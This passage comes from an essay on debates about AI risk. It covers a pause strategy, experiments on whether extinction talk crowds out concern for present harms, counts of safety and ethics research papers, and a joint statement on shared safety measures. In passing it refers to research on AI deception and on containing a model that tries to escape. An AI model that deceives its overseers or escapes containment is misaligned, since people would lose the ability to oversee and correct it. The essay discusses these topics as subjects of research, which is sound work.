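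Bostrom often favors reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A short pause would help only if researchers already knew how to use it. In his model, if safety research makes no progress, waiting achieves nothing, and he would launch at once even at a 95 percent risk.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

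A researcher's best alternative might be to work on harm that AI already does. The editors of *Nature* took this view in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses. They told people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday while AI poses risks today, and wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". They were claiming that attention to one danger takes attention away from the other.

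*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation or about benefits, and a control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, or how likely and how serious those harms were.

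The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than extinction.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After a correction for the number of tests, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The larger third experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction, which could easily have been due to chance.

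This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which readers have a fixed amount of worry. But the experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, so they are much weaker evidence about institutions, where a minister's hours and a conference's places are limited. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

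Talk of extinction may not mobilize people very well either. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), researchers who want more public pressure on AI policy argue that warnings of extinction have not produced a lasting movement. They tested messages on 1,063 people and think campaigners would do better to talk about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health.

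### Counting the researchers

Competition for research effort is easier to measure. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety grew from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of papers. Ethics, which includes work on discrimination and privacy, stayed between about 5 and 7 percent, and safety overtook it in 2025. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) found a similar trend at three of the largest conferences, from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only the two that had already taken place. The 2 percent figure in DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) covers 2017 to 2022 and is out of date.

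The number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same six years, roughly as fast as the conferences grew, so safety did not grow by shrinking ethics. Ethics might have grown faster if safety had been less fashionable, but we can't tell that from the number of papers.

Silva's own objection is about what the word "safety" covers. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Some papers found that filters for toxic language harm people who use African American English, but these papers counted as ethics even though a safety measure caused the harm. Silva's definitions automatically put most work on bias under ethics, which explains some of the pattern. But the papers' wording also supports the objection, since only 3 of 254 papers focused on race describe the harm in terms of safety. Silva worries that companies build tests for the dangers in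 their frameworks, and that those tests then determine which research gets money.

Little of this "safety" research is about losing control. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers Silva counted are about looking inside models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave. Control, deception, tests for dangerous abilities and biological risk account for 28 papers in six years. The other count, which uses different categories and conferences, has about 100. Both counts miss a good deal, because researchers often publish this work in company reports, on blogs or at workshops.

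So the AI Futures Project's claim that work on bias and fairness greatly outnumbers work on catastrophic misalignment and Silva's claim that safety has overtaken ethics can both be true. The narrower count matters more to someone choosing what to work on next. Hundreds of people already study the inside of models, but very few study how to contain a model that is trying to escape, so another person may add more there, provided that anything useful can be done there yet.

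### Measures that both camps accept

In July 2025 a two-day workshop in Washington brought together people from the two main camps to look for strong disagreements about the near future, but they couldn't find any. Kokotajlo and two colleagues from the AI Futures Project then wrote a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, which Asterisk published that November.

They agree that nobody has solved alignment, even for current systems, and that research on aligning current and future systems deserves funding. Their examples include monitoring models' written reasoning, examining their internals, supervising work that is hard to check, and studying how training generalizes. They would treat every system as possibly misaligned and keep current AI from controlling anything critical, such as nuclear weapons or data centers. They also want independent auditors to test systems during and after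 training, and governments to have enough expertise to notice if a company is secretly automating its own research.

If people this far apart agree, it's hard to call that kind of research premature in any sense. They still disagree about whether other controls would hold against a superhuman AI. The remaining dispute is about research that would be useful *only* for a superintelligence, where the start date and the other quantities still matter.

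The forecasts in the statement went out of date sooner than its recommendations. Everyone who signed it thought strong AGI, meaning AI that does virtually everything as well as the best people but faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029. The three AI Futures Project members gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. A year later, their group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. None of the measures they had agreed on with Narayanan and Kapoor depended on the earlier dates.

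Both camps want better ways to tell which future is coming, and they were working on some together. Existing benchmarks won't help much, because both camps expected AI to match experts on most of them within a few years, possibly as early as 2027 or 2028. Nor would it help to check whether AI can reliably book a flight to Paris by the end of 2029, since neither camp would have been very surprised if it still couldn't. The speed of AI research might be a better test, because the AI Futures Project expects it to rise dramatically once AI does all the research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and experience to hold it back. Narayanan and Kapoor have said they are more likely to be wrong about AI as a whole if AI learns to improve itself. METR's assessment at Anthropic was an early attempt to measure this, and repeating it every few months at several companies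 would show whether the acceleration continues.
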